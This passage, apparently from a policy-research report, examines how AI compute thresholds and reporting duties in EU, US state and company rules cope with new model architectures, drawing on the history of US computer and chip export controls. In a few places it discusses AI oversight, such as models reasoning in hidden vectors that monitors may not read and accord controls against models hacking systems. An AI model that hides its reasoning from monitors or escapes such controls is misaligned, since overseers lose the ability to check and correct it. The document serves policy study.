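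According to a footnote in the guidelines, only the compute criteria can trigger a notification until the Commission adds other indicators through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, so a gain in capability does not start the notification period. Yet the Act classifies a model as having systemic risk, and the provider's duties begin, as soon as the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, whatever its compute. A provider may therefore have to assess and reduce systemic risks without having to tell the Commission that it has such a model.

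The Act may be stricter than the footnote. When the guidelines explain fines for failing to notify, they refer to models that meet the Act's condition of high-impact capabilities and don't mention compute. A court could prefer the stricter reading, since the guidelines don't bind courts. But it would be hard to determine when such a duty starts, because a provider can't compare its model with the best ones before testing it.

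In California, developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. New York allows 72 hours. Reportable incidents include catastrophic harm and loss of control that injures someone, definitions that fit any architecture. But both laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so neither would require a developer to report deaths caused by a very efficient model trained with a tenth of that.

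California's transparency report also depends on deployment, so a developer that keeps a model for its own use doesn't have to publish one. This has become more important since Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The statute partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The European notification avoids this gap because the provider has to make it before or during training.

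### New assessments under the Code of Practice

Providers can voluntarily sign and follow the EU's Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to what the European Commission calls "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". According to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who drafted it assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties and warned that the 10^25 compute threshold might soon stop serving its purpose.

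*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires providers to run quick tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's lifecycle. As well as training compute, these can be based on, for example, time, stages of development, user access, inference compute or affordances, which are the tools and other means of acting that a model has. Each provider chooses its own trigger points and has to justify them to the AI Office. The maker of a looped model could, for example, promise to test it whenever the maximum permitted number of passes doubles. Another provider could rely mainly on training compute, and the AI Office would then have to judge whether that was appropriate.

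These quick tests don't have to meet the Code's standards for bringing out a model's full abilities. So a test of a looped model that runs the loop only a few times may miss an ability that appears with more passes, as the results of Geiping and colleagues suggest.

A provider must carry out a full assessment before it places the model on the market, and again if its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold. One example in the Code is a material change in capabilities through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". This covers extra passes in a looped model and extra steps in a text-diffusion model, even if the weights stay the same. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before customers get the new version. It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, which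 helps with models that keep learning. It may skip that update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed.

Providers can avoid some of this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that they have already assessed or that was on the market before the Code appeared. They don't have to update the report every six months, publish summaries or give outside evaluators free access. The model must meet three conditions:

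- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause a systemic risk.
- Its scores on suitable light-weight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences.
- It has no known differences, including in "relevant architectural details", that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and the provider has no other good reason to think that the risk is materially higher.

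The last condition matters when a provider converts a transformer to reason in hidden vectors. The model's benchmark scores might not change, but the provider would still have to consider whether the loss of readable reasoning made the model riskier. However, the provider itself makes the first judgement about this.

The Code also requires a provider's report to contain the information that the AI Office needs to understand material changes in systemic risk. Examples include a summary of any "novel architectures" that make models substantially more efficient or capable than existing designs do, and information about whether a model's chain of thought has become harder for people to read. The AI Office may allow a provider to submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if the provider sends an interim version with this information without delay.

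This is the most explicit provision on new architectures in any of these rules, but it applies only to models with systemic risk. Architectures that greatly improve efficiency are also the most likely to keep a model below 10^25 FLOP, where the AI Office receives no notification that would lead it to expect a report.

### What the reports contain

The notification is short. The provider gives the amount of compute to two significant figures and describes how it estimated it. A provider that estimates compute from the number of chips it used and how long they ran can do so without describing the network, so the Commission might not learn from the notification that a model is looped.

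*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) gives signatories a more detailed documentation form, which covers general-purpose models with and without systemic risk. Providers give companies that build on the model their share of the information without being asked, but give the AI Office its share only on request. Several fields in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* fit a dense transformer with fixed weights better than other designs.

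| Field | What the provider enters | Difficulty with other designs |
|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | A general description, ideally about 20 words | Little room to explain how training differs from use |
| Total model size | Total number of parameters | No place for active parameters or the number of passes |
| Model authenticity | Evidence such as a secure hash, a short code calculated from the model's files | The hash changes whenever a model that keeps learning updates its weights |
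| Maximum input size | A limit for text, images and so on, or "N/A" | A recurrent model may have no limit, but "N/A" doesn't show how much it remembers |
| Number of data points | Size of the training, testing and validation data | The figure keeps growing if the model learns after release |
| Model dependencies | Earlier models that the provider modified or fine-tuned | Probably omits a parent model used only for distillation |
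| Inference compute | Operations needed for a task that the provider chooses | The result depends on the number of passes or steps |

A provider could give a useful warning within twenty words, such as "hybrid looped mixture-of-experts model, two of 64 experts active, core layers repeated up to 32 times per token". The form also has a field of about 100 words for the main design choices.

The field for model size is more misleading. It would list DeepSeek-V3 as having 671 billion parameters, without mentioning that the model uses 37 billion for each token. The looped model of Geiping and colleagues would fall in the 500 million to 5 billion range, although with 32 passes it does as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with about 50 billion parameters. Companies that build on a model see only the range, so they could badly misjudge its running costs.

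This field comes from the AI Act. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) lists "the architecture and number of parameters" as part of the minimum technical documentation, and the European Commission's text of Annex XII includes the same item for companies that build on the model. Because these are minimum requirements, the form could also include active parameters and passes without changing the Act.

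The field for inference compute could reveal a looped model's unusual compute use, but the provider chooses the task and the settings. The form's example task is generating 100,000 tokens. For the model of Geiping and colleagues, that takes 1.6 × 10^15 operations with 4 passes and about 2 × 10^16 with 64. A provider could honestly report the lower figure even if customers could use the higher setting. Reporting figures for both the default and the highest setting would solve this problem.

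Most of the other fields work for any architecture. They cover names, dates, licences, distribution, intended uses, required hardware and software, data sources and cleaning, and energy use. The free-text field for the training process allows about 400 words, which is enough to explain an unusual method.

Training compute and training time are also independent of the architecture, and the AI Office can check one against the other. Suppose a provider reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP and 2 × 10^5 days of H100 chip time. That is 1.73 × 10^10 chip-seconds, enough for at most 1.7 × 10^25 operations at 16-bit precision. The reported compute is 47% of that maximum, which is a plausible utilisation. The check is rough because the form requires only one significant figure for chip time, so 2 × 10^5 could mean anything from 1.5 × 10^5 to 2.5 × 10^5 days.

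Samwald and colleagues set additional requirements for providers of models with systemic risk. These providers must describe the model's architecture, how it differs from their other models, and how they brought out the model's abilities in tests. They must also keep a detailed description of the architecture for at least ten years in case the AI Office requests it.

Under the Code, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must eventually explain which outputs led to the incident and what contributed to those outputs, including the inputs. If a model has a memory that changes during use, the relevant inputs may go back months, and later text may have replaced the memory that produced the harmful output.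 The Code states that such information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" and calls for providers to keep records in advance. For such a model, providers would need to save copies of the memory as well as the conversations.

The Code's definition of stolen weights is also broader than California's because it includes "associated assets", which could cover saved memories, routing code or a lookup table.

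The transparency report that California requires from developers contains little that depends on architecture. Developers describe the model's intended uses, its types of output and restrictions on its use, and the largest ones add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law doesn't require them to publish the model's parameter count, training compute or design. The required fields therefore don't become outdated when designs change, but the state also doesn't learn about those changes from the report.

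### Company safety policies

AI companies began publishing their own safety policies in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve that have done so. Each policy describes which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them.

Several early versions of company safety policies used effective compute to decide when to test models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment if a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last model assessed, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Google DeepMind's first policy, from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's first draft, from 2023, called for tests at every twofold increase and after any "major algorithmic breakthrough", a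 phrase broad enough to include a new architecture.

These triggers suited new architectures better than a raw-compute threshold. Suppose Anthropic had last assessed a dense model trained with 10^25 FLOP and then trained a looped model with 8 × 10^24. If the older methods would have needed 5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the looped model, its effective compute would have been five times the dense model's, and the policy would have required an assessment even though raw compute had fallen. However, a company has to test a model to some extent before it can calculate effective compute.

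More recent versions rely on other triggers.

| Policy | Version | What leads to an assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026 | Mainly the calendar, with a Risk Report every three to six months |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 | Release of a frontier model; a large gain in capability, including in important internal agents; a significant change in how people can use a model |
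| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3, September 2025 | First release of a frontier model; later versions with important new abilities or materially better performance |

Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic updated its policy from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026. The details for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are correct as of the dates in the table and may have changed since.

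None of these triggers depends on a model's architecture or training compute. Under OpenAI's policy, a looped model with a large gain in capability would need an assessment, but OpenAI would decide whether the gain was large enough. Anthropic's reporting schedule gives the company less discretion, but a new model may be in use for months before the next report. GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes the reporting interval and notes that Anthropic calls the safety goals in its accompanying roadmap "no hard commitments".

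Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses the coverage of unreleased models, which matters while the company is holding back new releases. It also lists recent changes to the thresholds for automating AI research and for developing biological and chemical weapons. Both thresholds are based on capability, so they apply however efficient a model is. According to Anthropic's changelog, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review of these reports since April 2026. A reviewer could check, for instance, whether the company had tested a looped model with enough passes.

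### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, attaches to companies and not to individual models above a threshold. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four kinds of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that prevent it from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways
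- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The passages in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) contain no compute threshold or definition of a frontier model. Switching to an architecture that uses less compute therefore can't take a model out of the accord, but a company can decide that a particular model isn't at the frontier.

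*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates that the companies agreed on in December.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal team that monitors model safety; hire an external auditor; announce a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for these controls into effect; try to convene the board committee that reviews compliance |

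The promises are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor might confirm that a company's monitoring system works as designed without checking whether it can monitor a model that reasons in hidden vectors. The minimum standards due in January would be a natural place to require that check.

A separate executive order from June 2026 lets the federal government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, though participation is voluntary (Newsday, 2026). In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition urged the president to release the still-confidential framework for these reviews. Without it, outsiders couldn't tell whether compute, capability or something else determined which systems the government examined.

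### A looped model just below the European threshold

Suppose a company trains a looped language model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, correctly counted, and it matches the best models available. If those models took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the new design is about 60 times as efficient, a somewhat smaller gain than Gundlach and colleagues estimate for the transformer in 2017. The company offers the model in every place listed in the table.

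| Rule or policy | Does it apply? | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU, duties for all general-purpose models | Yes | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, even if the release is open-source |
| EU, notification | No, on the Commission's reading | Monitor compute and notify if the total will pass 10^25 |
| EU, duties for systemic risk | Yes, because of the model's capabilities | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
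| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | If the company has signed it | Submit a full report before release, including a summary of the new architecture |
| California | No | Nothing under Senate Bill 53 for this model |
| New York, from January 2027 | No | Nothing under the RAISE Act for this model |
| South Korea | No | None of the safety duties that depend on 10^26 FLOP |
| Company safety policy | If the company has one | Whatever its own policy requires |
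| White House accord | If the company is one of the six signatories | Include the model in its controls and audits, if it counts as a frontier model |

The European duties for systemic risk are the only binding ones in the table that depend on what the model can do. Whether they apply depends at first on whether the company is willing to conclude that its own model is among the most advanced. If the company says nothing, the Commission has to find the model another way, perhaps from public benchmark results, and can then designate it as posing systemic risk.

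The company also has little room for further training in Europe. Another 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning would bring the total to the threshold, and anything more would require a notification.

In the United States, the outcome depends mostly on who built the model. Google or OpenAI would have its own policy and the accord to follow, although neither is a law. The two state laws would not require a new company that had signed nothing to publish a report or tell either state about a serious incident. California's law would require both of a competitor that trained a much weaker dense model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

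## Past architecture shifts and past technical thresholds

A looped model that matches leading models with a sixtieth of their compute is still hypothetical. But developers have changed how they build leading models several times since 2017, and the US government has set numerical limits on computer hardware since the early 1990s. Both histories give some evidence of how often technical rules stop working and how long they take to fix.

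### From first paper to leading models

The table runs from the paper that introduced each method in roughly its modern form to the first leading models known to use it.

| Shift | Paper | First leading models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks to transformers | June 2017 | OpenAI's GPT, June 2018; Google's BERT, October 2018 | 1 year |
| Dense to mixture-of-experts | January 2017 | Mistral's Mixtral, December 2023; Google's Gemini 1.5, February 2024 | About 7 years |
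| Attention-only to hybrid | June 2020 (linear attention) | MiniMax-01, January 2025; Qwen3.5, 2026 | About 4½ years |
| Immediate answers to long reasoning | January 2022 (chain-of-thought prompting) | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | Under 3 years |

Some of these dates depend heavily on what counts as a leading model. Google researchers first put large numbers of experts between the layers of a recurrent network, a few months before the transformer appeared. By early 2021 Google had trained the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The lag would shrink to four years if that research model counts, or to about six if the first to count is GPT-4, which outsiders have long believed to be a mixture of experts.

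The date for hybrids is even less certain. The lag is only about a year if measured from Mamba, the December 2023 recurrent design that revived interest in the idea. The shift is also incomplete. The Chinese company MiniMax used mostly linear attention in its January 2025 model but returned to full attention in its M2 model that October.

A reasoning model can be an ordinary transformer that the developer has trained differently and allows to write more, so long reasoning is not a new architecture. It belongs in the comparison because it changed what a regulator could learn from training compute and test scores.

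The wait for a leading looped model has been longer than for any other design in the table except mixture-of-experts. *UniPool* (2026), a paper on mixture-of-experts models, dates the Universal Transformer, an early looped design, to 2019 in its bibliography. Seven years later, the best-known candidate for a leading looped model is OpenAI's Astra, but OpenAI has not confirmed that it is looped.

A year gives a legislature little time to respond. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. The longer lags would have given lawmakers enough time, but only if they had known which papers to take seriously. Researchers proposed many other replacements for standard attention in these years, and most never reached a leading model.

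### Designs in use in 2026

Mixture-of-experts is now the normal design among leading models with published weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report from June, describes a model that keeps the fine-grained experts of DeepSeek-V3 and also uses them in place of the dense feed-forward blocks that V3 still had in its first few layers.

In those early layers, V4 uses a fixed formula, called a hash function, instead of a trained router. The function assigns each token to its experts according to the token's number in the vocabulary. Under California's definition, the experts' parameters count as weights, but the hash function does not, because training never adjusts it.

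Hybrid models have spread less evenly. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models are hybrids, while other developers have kept attention in every layer and looked for ways to make it more efficient. Nearly all the leading open-weight models can also produce long reasoning.

Developers mostly do not disclose the architectures of leading closed models. Google has said that several Gemini models are mixtures of experts, but OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture and size from its 2023 technical report, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic normally publishes such details. The dates in this chronology therefore show when each shift became publicly known. A closed developer may have made the same change a year or two earlier, and a regulator who relied on published papers would not have known.

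### Four clauses tested against past shifts

The table shows how four legal clauses would have held up if a legislature had adopted them just before each of these shifts. The clauses are a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the 6PD shortcut for counting compute, a definition of weights as numbers that training adjusts, and a duty to test one fixed checkpoint under a token limit.

| Clause | Recurrent to transformer | Dense to mixture-of-experts | Attention-only to hybrid | Immediate answers to long reasoning |
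|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Proxy failure | Works, slightly weaker | Works | Proxy failure |
| 6PD shortcut | Works | Measurement failure | Works | Measurement failure |
| Definition of weights | Works | Works | Works, but leaves out saved states | Works |
| Test of a fixed checkpoint | Works | Works | Works if the tester resets the state | Proxy failure |

No language model in 2017 or for several years afterwards would have reached a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a fair test of the first shift uses a lower threshold, set to catch the largest recurrent models of the time. Transformers needed so much less compute for the same performance that a capable one could have stayed below that threshold. This failure would have mattered mainly for smaller developers, because the leading companies used the savings to train bigger models and would soon have crossed the threshold anyway.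 OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, far more than anyone had used for a language model in 2017.

The 6PD shortcut would have remained accurate when the transformer arrived because early models read short texts. The first GPT had a context of 512 tokens and a width of 768, so by the ratio that Kaplan and colleagues give, attention added only 512 / (12 × 768), or about 6%, to the compute used by the parameters. The shortcut would have failed for mixture-of-experts models by overstating their compute, as it does 18-fold for DeepSeek-V3. It would have understated the compute for reinforcement learning on long reasoning, because it leaves out the answers that a model generates during training.

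The checkpoint test fails only for long reasoning. If the rule had capped answers at 500 tokens, a generous limit for 2022 models, a reasoning model would often have run out of tokens before reaching its answer. Its low score would have been accurate for that limit but would not have shown what customers could do with the model.

Five of the 16 combinations fail outright. Three of those failures come from long reasoning, which did not change the architecture, and the other two come from the 12 combinations involving the three actual architecture changes. None of the five is a definition failure. The designs most likely to cause definition failures, such as models that keep learning after release or store memories in their own parameters, are not yet standard among leading models.

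The table probably makes the clauses look more durable than they are, because they were written in the 2020s, when the transformer was already dominant and lawyers could see which terms had lasted. A drafter in 2016 might have defined a large model by its number of layers or by the weeks it spent in training, and either definition would have become outdated.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a newsletter article published while President Biden's executive order was in force, shows how hard it was to judge these risks in advance. It named state-space models, particularly Mamba, among the advances that would undermine compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26. Developers have since added recurrent layers to leading models as one part of a hybrid architecture, but the gain in efficiency has been modest. The article's broader argument, that many small savings in compute add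 up and spread to smaller companies, has held up better than its prediction about state-space models.

### Speed limits for exported computers

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the US limit on exports of fast computers, which could help a foreign government design weapons or simulate nuclear tests. In 1991, the Commerce Department began measuring these computers' speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), using a formula called composite theoretical performance that was based on processor specifications. GAO cautioned in 1998 that a higher MTOPS figure meant greater theoretical speed, not better performance on a given task.

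*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces how the limit rose. From 1996, the limit depended on the destination. The later rows apply to "tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia and India.

| Year | Exports above this level needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian users, 2,000 for military users |
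| 1999 | 12,300 for civilian users, 6,500 for military users |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. The comparison is loose because the first figures applied to more countries. Within tier 3 alone, the civilian limit rose 27-fold between 1996 and 2002. Presidents announced five increases from July 1999 to January 2002, and each one still needed an implementing rule. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) implemented the 28,000 limit, and another of the bureau's rules (2002) implemented the 190,000 limit.

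The government based these limits largely on what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 it expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, and it set the limit at 28,000. The figure of 190,000 matched a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer was rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so a shop could sell a machine that would have needed a licence for export to China eight years earlier.

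The limits had little to do with military usefulness. The designers of the F-22 fighter used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, about a two-hundredth of the 2002 limit. The law required the President to tell Congress about all military uses of computers below a proposed new limit. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) found that the President's August 2000 report covered 22 uses, although a study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed 172. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on computers rated between the old limit of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one of 28,000.

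A regulator who raises an AI threshold whenever the leading companies pass it would make the same choice. The rule would still cover a manageable number of models, but the threshold would become a worse and worse indicator of danger.

### Clusters and new processors

Raising the limit didn't help with clusters, which customers could assemble themselves by networking ordinary computers to share a large calculation. Commerce's technical advisers reported in May 1999 that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. The civilian limit for tier 3 was then 7,000, and still only 28,000 after the increases of 2000. A buyer could therefore import many small computers without a licence and link them to get more speed than the rules allowed in one large machine. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned in an analysis that ignoring this "leads to a false sense of security".

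Clusters were an imperfect substitute. According to the analysis, linking the machines added only 10% to 30% to their cost, but commercial clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Some calculations can't be split into parts that run side by side, and some battlefield uses need an answer too quickly for a cluster. Controls on single fast machines could still work for those tasks, if the tasks mattered enough. GAO still concluded that the system as a whole was ineffective, because it controlled individual computers while the capability came from combining them.

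The formula was also inaccurate for the computers it was meant for. A rating in MTOPS depended mostly on a processor's clock rate, the number of steps it takes per second, and ignored how fast the processor could fetch data from memory and how fast data moved between components. In December 1997, a group of officials, industry representatives and academics found that differences in design could make real performance differ from the rating by a factor of two. The group still considered the measure adequate for a single processor, but advised the government to re-evaluate any such measure every two years.

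The error became systematic when manufacturers added processor instructions for sound and video that handle many short numbers at once, because the formula gave credit for them. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the government estimated that this overstated the scientific ability of cheap mass-market chips by up to a factor of two. The formula arguably also understated the performance of vector computers, expensive machines that apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and were especially useful for national security work. It had therefore become least accurate for comparing mass-market chips with vector computers, the comparison that mattered most to the government.

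In the terms used for AI rules, short-number instructions caused a proxy failure, because engineers could calculate the MTOPS figure correctly and still be misled by it. Clusters also caused a measurement failure, because multiplying one machine's rating by the number of machines ignored the time needed to hand out tasks and exchange results, and so gave too high a figure.

Commerce's advisers considered replacements and found problems with each. Counting processors seemed simple, but the industry couldn't agree on what a processor was. Linpack, a standard test program, measured real performance, but its results changed with the operating system, and some industry representatives expected designers to find ways around any fixed test.

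According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, supporters of MTOPS replied that an imperfect measure was better than none and gave everyone a common classification. The measure was also hard to change because a 1997 statute, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code, specified composite theoretical performance and a starting level of 2,000 MTOPS. President Clinton said in January 2001 that the controls no longer had a meaningful standard, but he kept them because the statute required it. In 2003 the House of Representatives rejected a repeal by 217 votes to 207.

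### The new formula of 2006

A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense Departments had already described MTOPS as a poor basis for export control. Commerce convened a panel of experts in 2004. The 40 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and related technology, agreed on a replacement for MTOPS in December 2005. The United States adopted it in April 2006, more than ten years after the study.

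The replacement is called Adjusted Peak Performance. It counts only additions and multiplications of numbers with at least 64 bits, which removes the credit for sound and video instructions, and it weights each processor by type:

APP = W₁ · R₁ + W₂ · R₂ + …

R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of operations per second. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. Ratings are in weighted teraflops (WT), and the new limit for tier 3 was 0.75 WT. At a peak speed of 2 trillion operations per second, a vector computer was rated 1.8 WT and needed a licence, while a non-vector computer was rated 0.6 WT and didn't.

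The government had thus made architecture part of the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the 0.3 weight as a rough approximation of how the two kinds of computer compare over a range of applications. Someone also has to decide which category a new design belongs to. A similar rule for AI would multiply training compute by one factor for dense transformers and another for, say, looped models. Officials would need reliable comparisons to set those factors, and developers would have a reason to argue that their models belong in the category with the lower factor.

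Changing the unit also made it hard to see how strict the new limit was. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export, with extensive conditions, since the previous increase in 2002. Under the new limit, 28 of them would have needed no licence. GAO couldn't determine why officials had chosen 0.75 WT over the other levels they considered, because the officials hadn't recorded how they decided. Commerce disputed the criticism, citing two years of discussions among agencies and a public list of the world's 500 fastest computers. Some of the loosening was deliberate, since the government wanted to stop controlling widely available machines, but it never fully explained the loosening to Congress.

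The conversion revealed old figures that nobody had updated. One procedure for reviewing licences exempted controlled computers of up to 500 MTOPS. After 1998 controls began only at 2,000 MTOPS, so the exemption no longer applied to anything, yet officials "repeatedly overlooked" it until 2006. Another entry still had a limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of Intel's 1980s 386 chip, and the new rule converted that limit to 0.00001 WT.

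The limit still became outdated, even with a better formula. The Wassenaar countries agreed in December 2009 to raise the limit, according to the official summary reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The President's report on the American change went to Congress in February 2011.

### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

The United States returned to performance limits in October 2022, this time for the chips that train AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The main control covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the second limit as 600 gigabytes per second in total over all connections.

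The second limit made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow connections should make a cluster less useful. But the rule covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so a chipmaker could escape it by lowering just one. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the same processing performance but a connection speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

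DeepSeek trained V3 on these H800s and partly compensated for their limited connections through the model's architecture. V3 restricted how many groups of machines could hold the experts for any one token, which reduced traffic between the groups. *DeepSeek-V4* drops that restriction and instead redesigns how the work is divided among chips. After the chip maker had designed its hardware around the limit on connection speed, a developer could thus partly design around it in the model.

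The government replaced the rule after a year. In the press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in October 2023 that it was removing connection speed as a criterion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set limits on two other quantities:

- total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number
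- performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres

A chip came under the strictest control if its total processing performance was at least 4,800, or if that figure was at least 1,600 and its density was at least 5.92. The H800 has the same peak as the H100, 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and scores about 15,800, more than three times the first limit. The A800 has the same peak as the A100, 312 trillion, and scores about 4,990, just above that limit. The new rule therefore covered both of the versions Nvidia made for China.

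The density limit addressed the old problem of clusters, in which a customer could buy many small chips, each below 4,800, and combine them. A chip with a total performance of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 6, so it comes under the strictest control even though its performance is only half the main limit. The Bureau also required exporters to notify it before sending certain chips with slightly lower performance to China, which showed it what manufacturers were designing just below the limits.

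It also fixed a measurement problem. Companies had pointed out that the performance figure in the 2022 rule could be calculated in several ways, and the Bureau agreed that its technical notes were not clear enough for everyone to get the same result. This problem arose even though manufacturers publish the specifications of finished chips. Training compute leaves more room for disagreement because it depends on the developer's own records.

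The controls changed again after 2023. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) described the original controls as "the first of a series of rules".

### How far these precedents apply to AI models

The MTOPS export limit applied to a computer's speed, whereas AI training thresholds apply to the total compute used in a training run. Buyers could get around the MTOPS limit by linking machines into a cluster, because officials rated each machine separately. Training compute includes the work of every chip used, so spreading a run over ten data centres makes it harder to observe but doesn't change the total. In this respect, the AI rules start from a better position than the computer controls did.

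Combining trained models is a closer parallel to clustering computers. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a method called mixture of agents, in which several language models are given each other's answers to improve on. Researchers combined six openly available models, each trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and got better results than GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of how well a model follows instructions. One test of general helpfulness is weak evidence about dangerous abilities, but a compute threshold for each model misses what the models can do together, just as a speed limit for each computer misses what a cluster can do.

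The commercial incentives also differ. Computer makers advertise speed, so they did not want to understate it, and they pressed the government to raise the limit. AI developers have to pay for compute. Hyperdimensional argues that they would try to use less of it even without regulation, and that a threshold gives them one more reason. As hardware gets cheaper, AI thresholds cover more models, just as the MTOPS limit came to cover ordinary computers. Efficient designs have the opposite effect because they let capable models fall below the threshold, and no company then has a reason to complain that the rule is out of date.

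Nvidia's chips for China suggest that companies will design products to stay below a threshold when doing so sacrifices little performance. Cutting connection speed reduced performance far less than cutting processing speed would have. Developers of leading models have no similarly easy way to stay below 10^25 FLOP, because less compute usually means a weaker model. They could more easily avoid a rule based on a secondary feature, such as total parameter count or a particular kind of layer.

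There have been too few past shifts to support a forecast. Only the transformer brought a very large gain in efficiency, so there has been one such jump in the ten years from 2017 to 2026. If these jumps occur at random and at a constant average rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from one jump every four centuries to one every two years. Starting the count in the year of the transformer also biases the estimated rate upwards.

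The export controls are also a small sample, and one agency wrote nearly all of them, but they show that repair times vary widely. Officials raised the MTOPS limit as often as twice in a year but took more than ten years to replace the formula. A statute named that formula, and officials wanted dozens of countries to change it together. They replaced the connection-speed limit in one year. The Bureau could rewrite that rule itself, and chips that escaped the limit were on sale to Chinese customers at the time.

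## How rules can be updated, and rules that do not use compute

The European Commission and the South Korean government can change their compute thresholds for AI models without passing a new law, but in California and New York the threshold of 10^26 operations is part of the statute.

### Who can change a threshold

| Rule | Who decides | What has to happen | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 threshold | European Commission, by delegated act | The Commission consults national experts; Parliament and the Council can object | Three to six months after adoption |
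| EU, guidelines on counting compute | European Commission | No outside body has to approve | Up to the Commission |
| South Korea, 10^26 threshold | National government, by presidential decree | The cabinet approves a revised decree | Probably months |
| California, 10^26 threshold | Legislature and governor | The Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, the first by 1 January 2027; the Legislature passes a bill | At least a year in most cases |
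| New York, 10^26 threshold | Legislature and governor | The legislature passes a bill; a state office can write rules on details | Up to the legislature |

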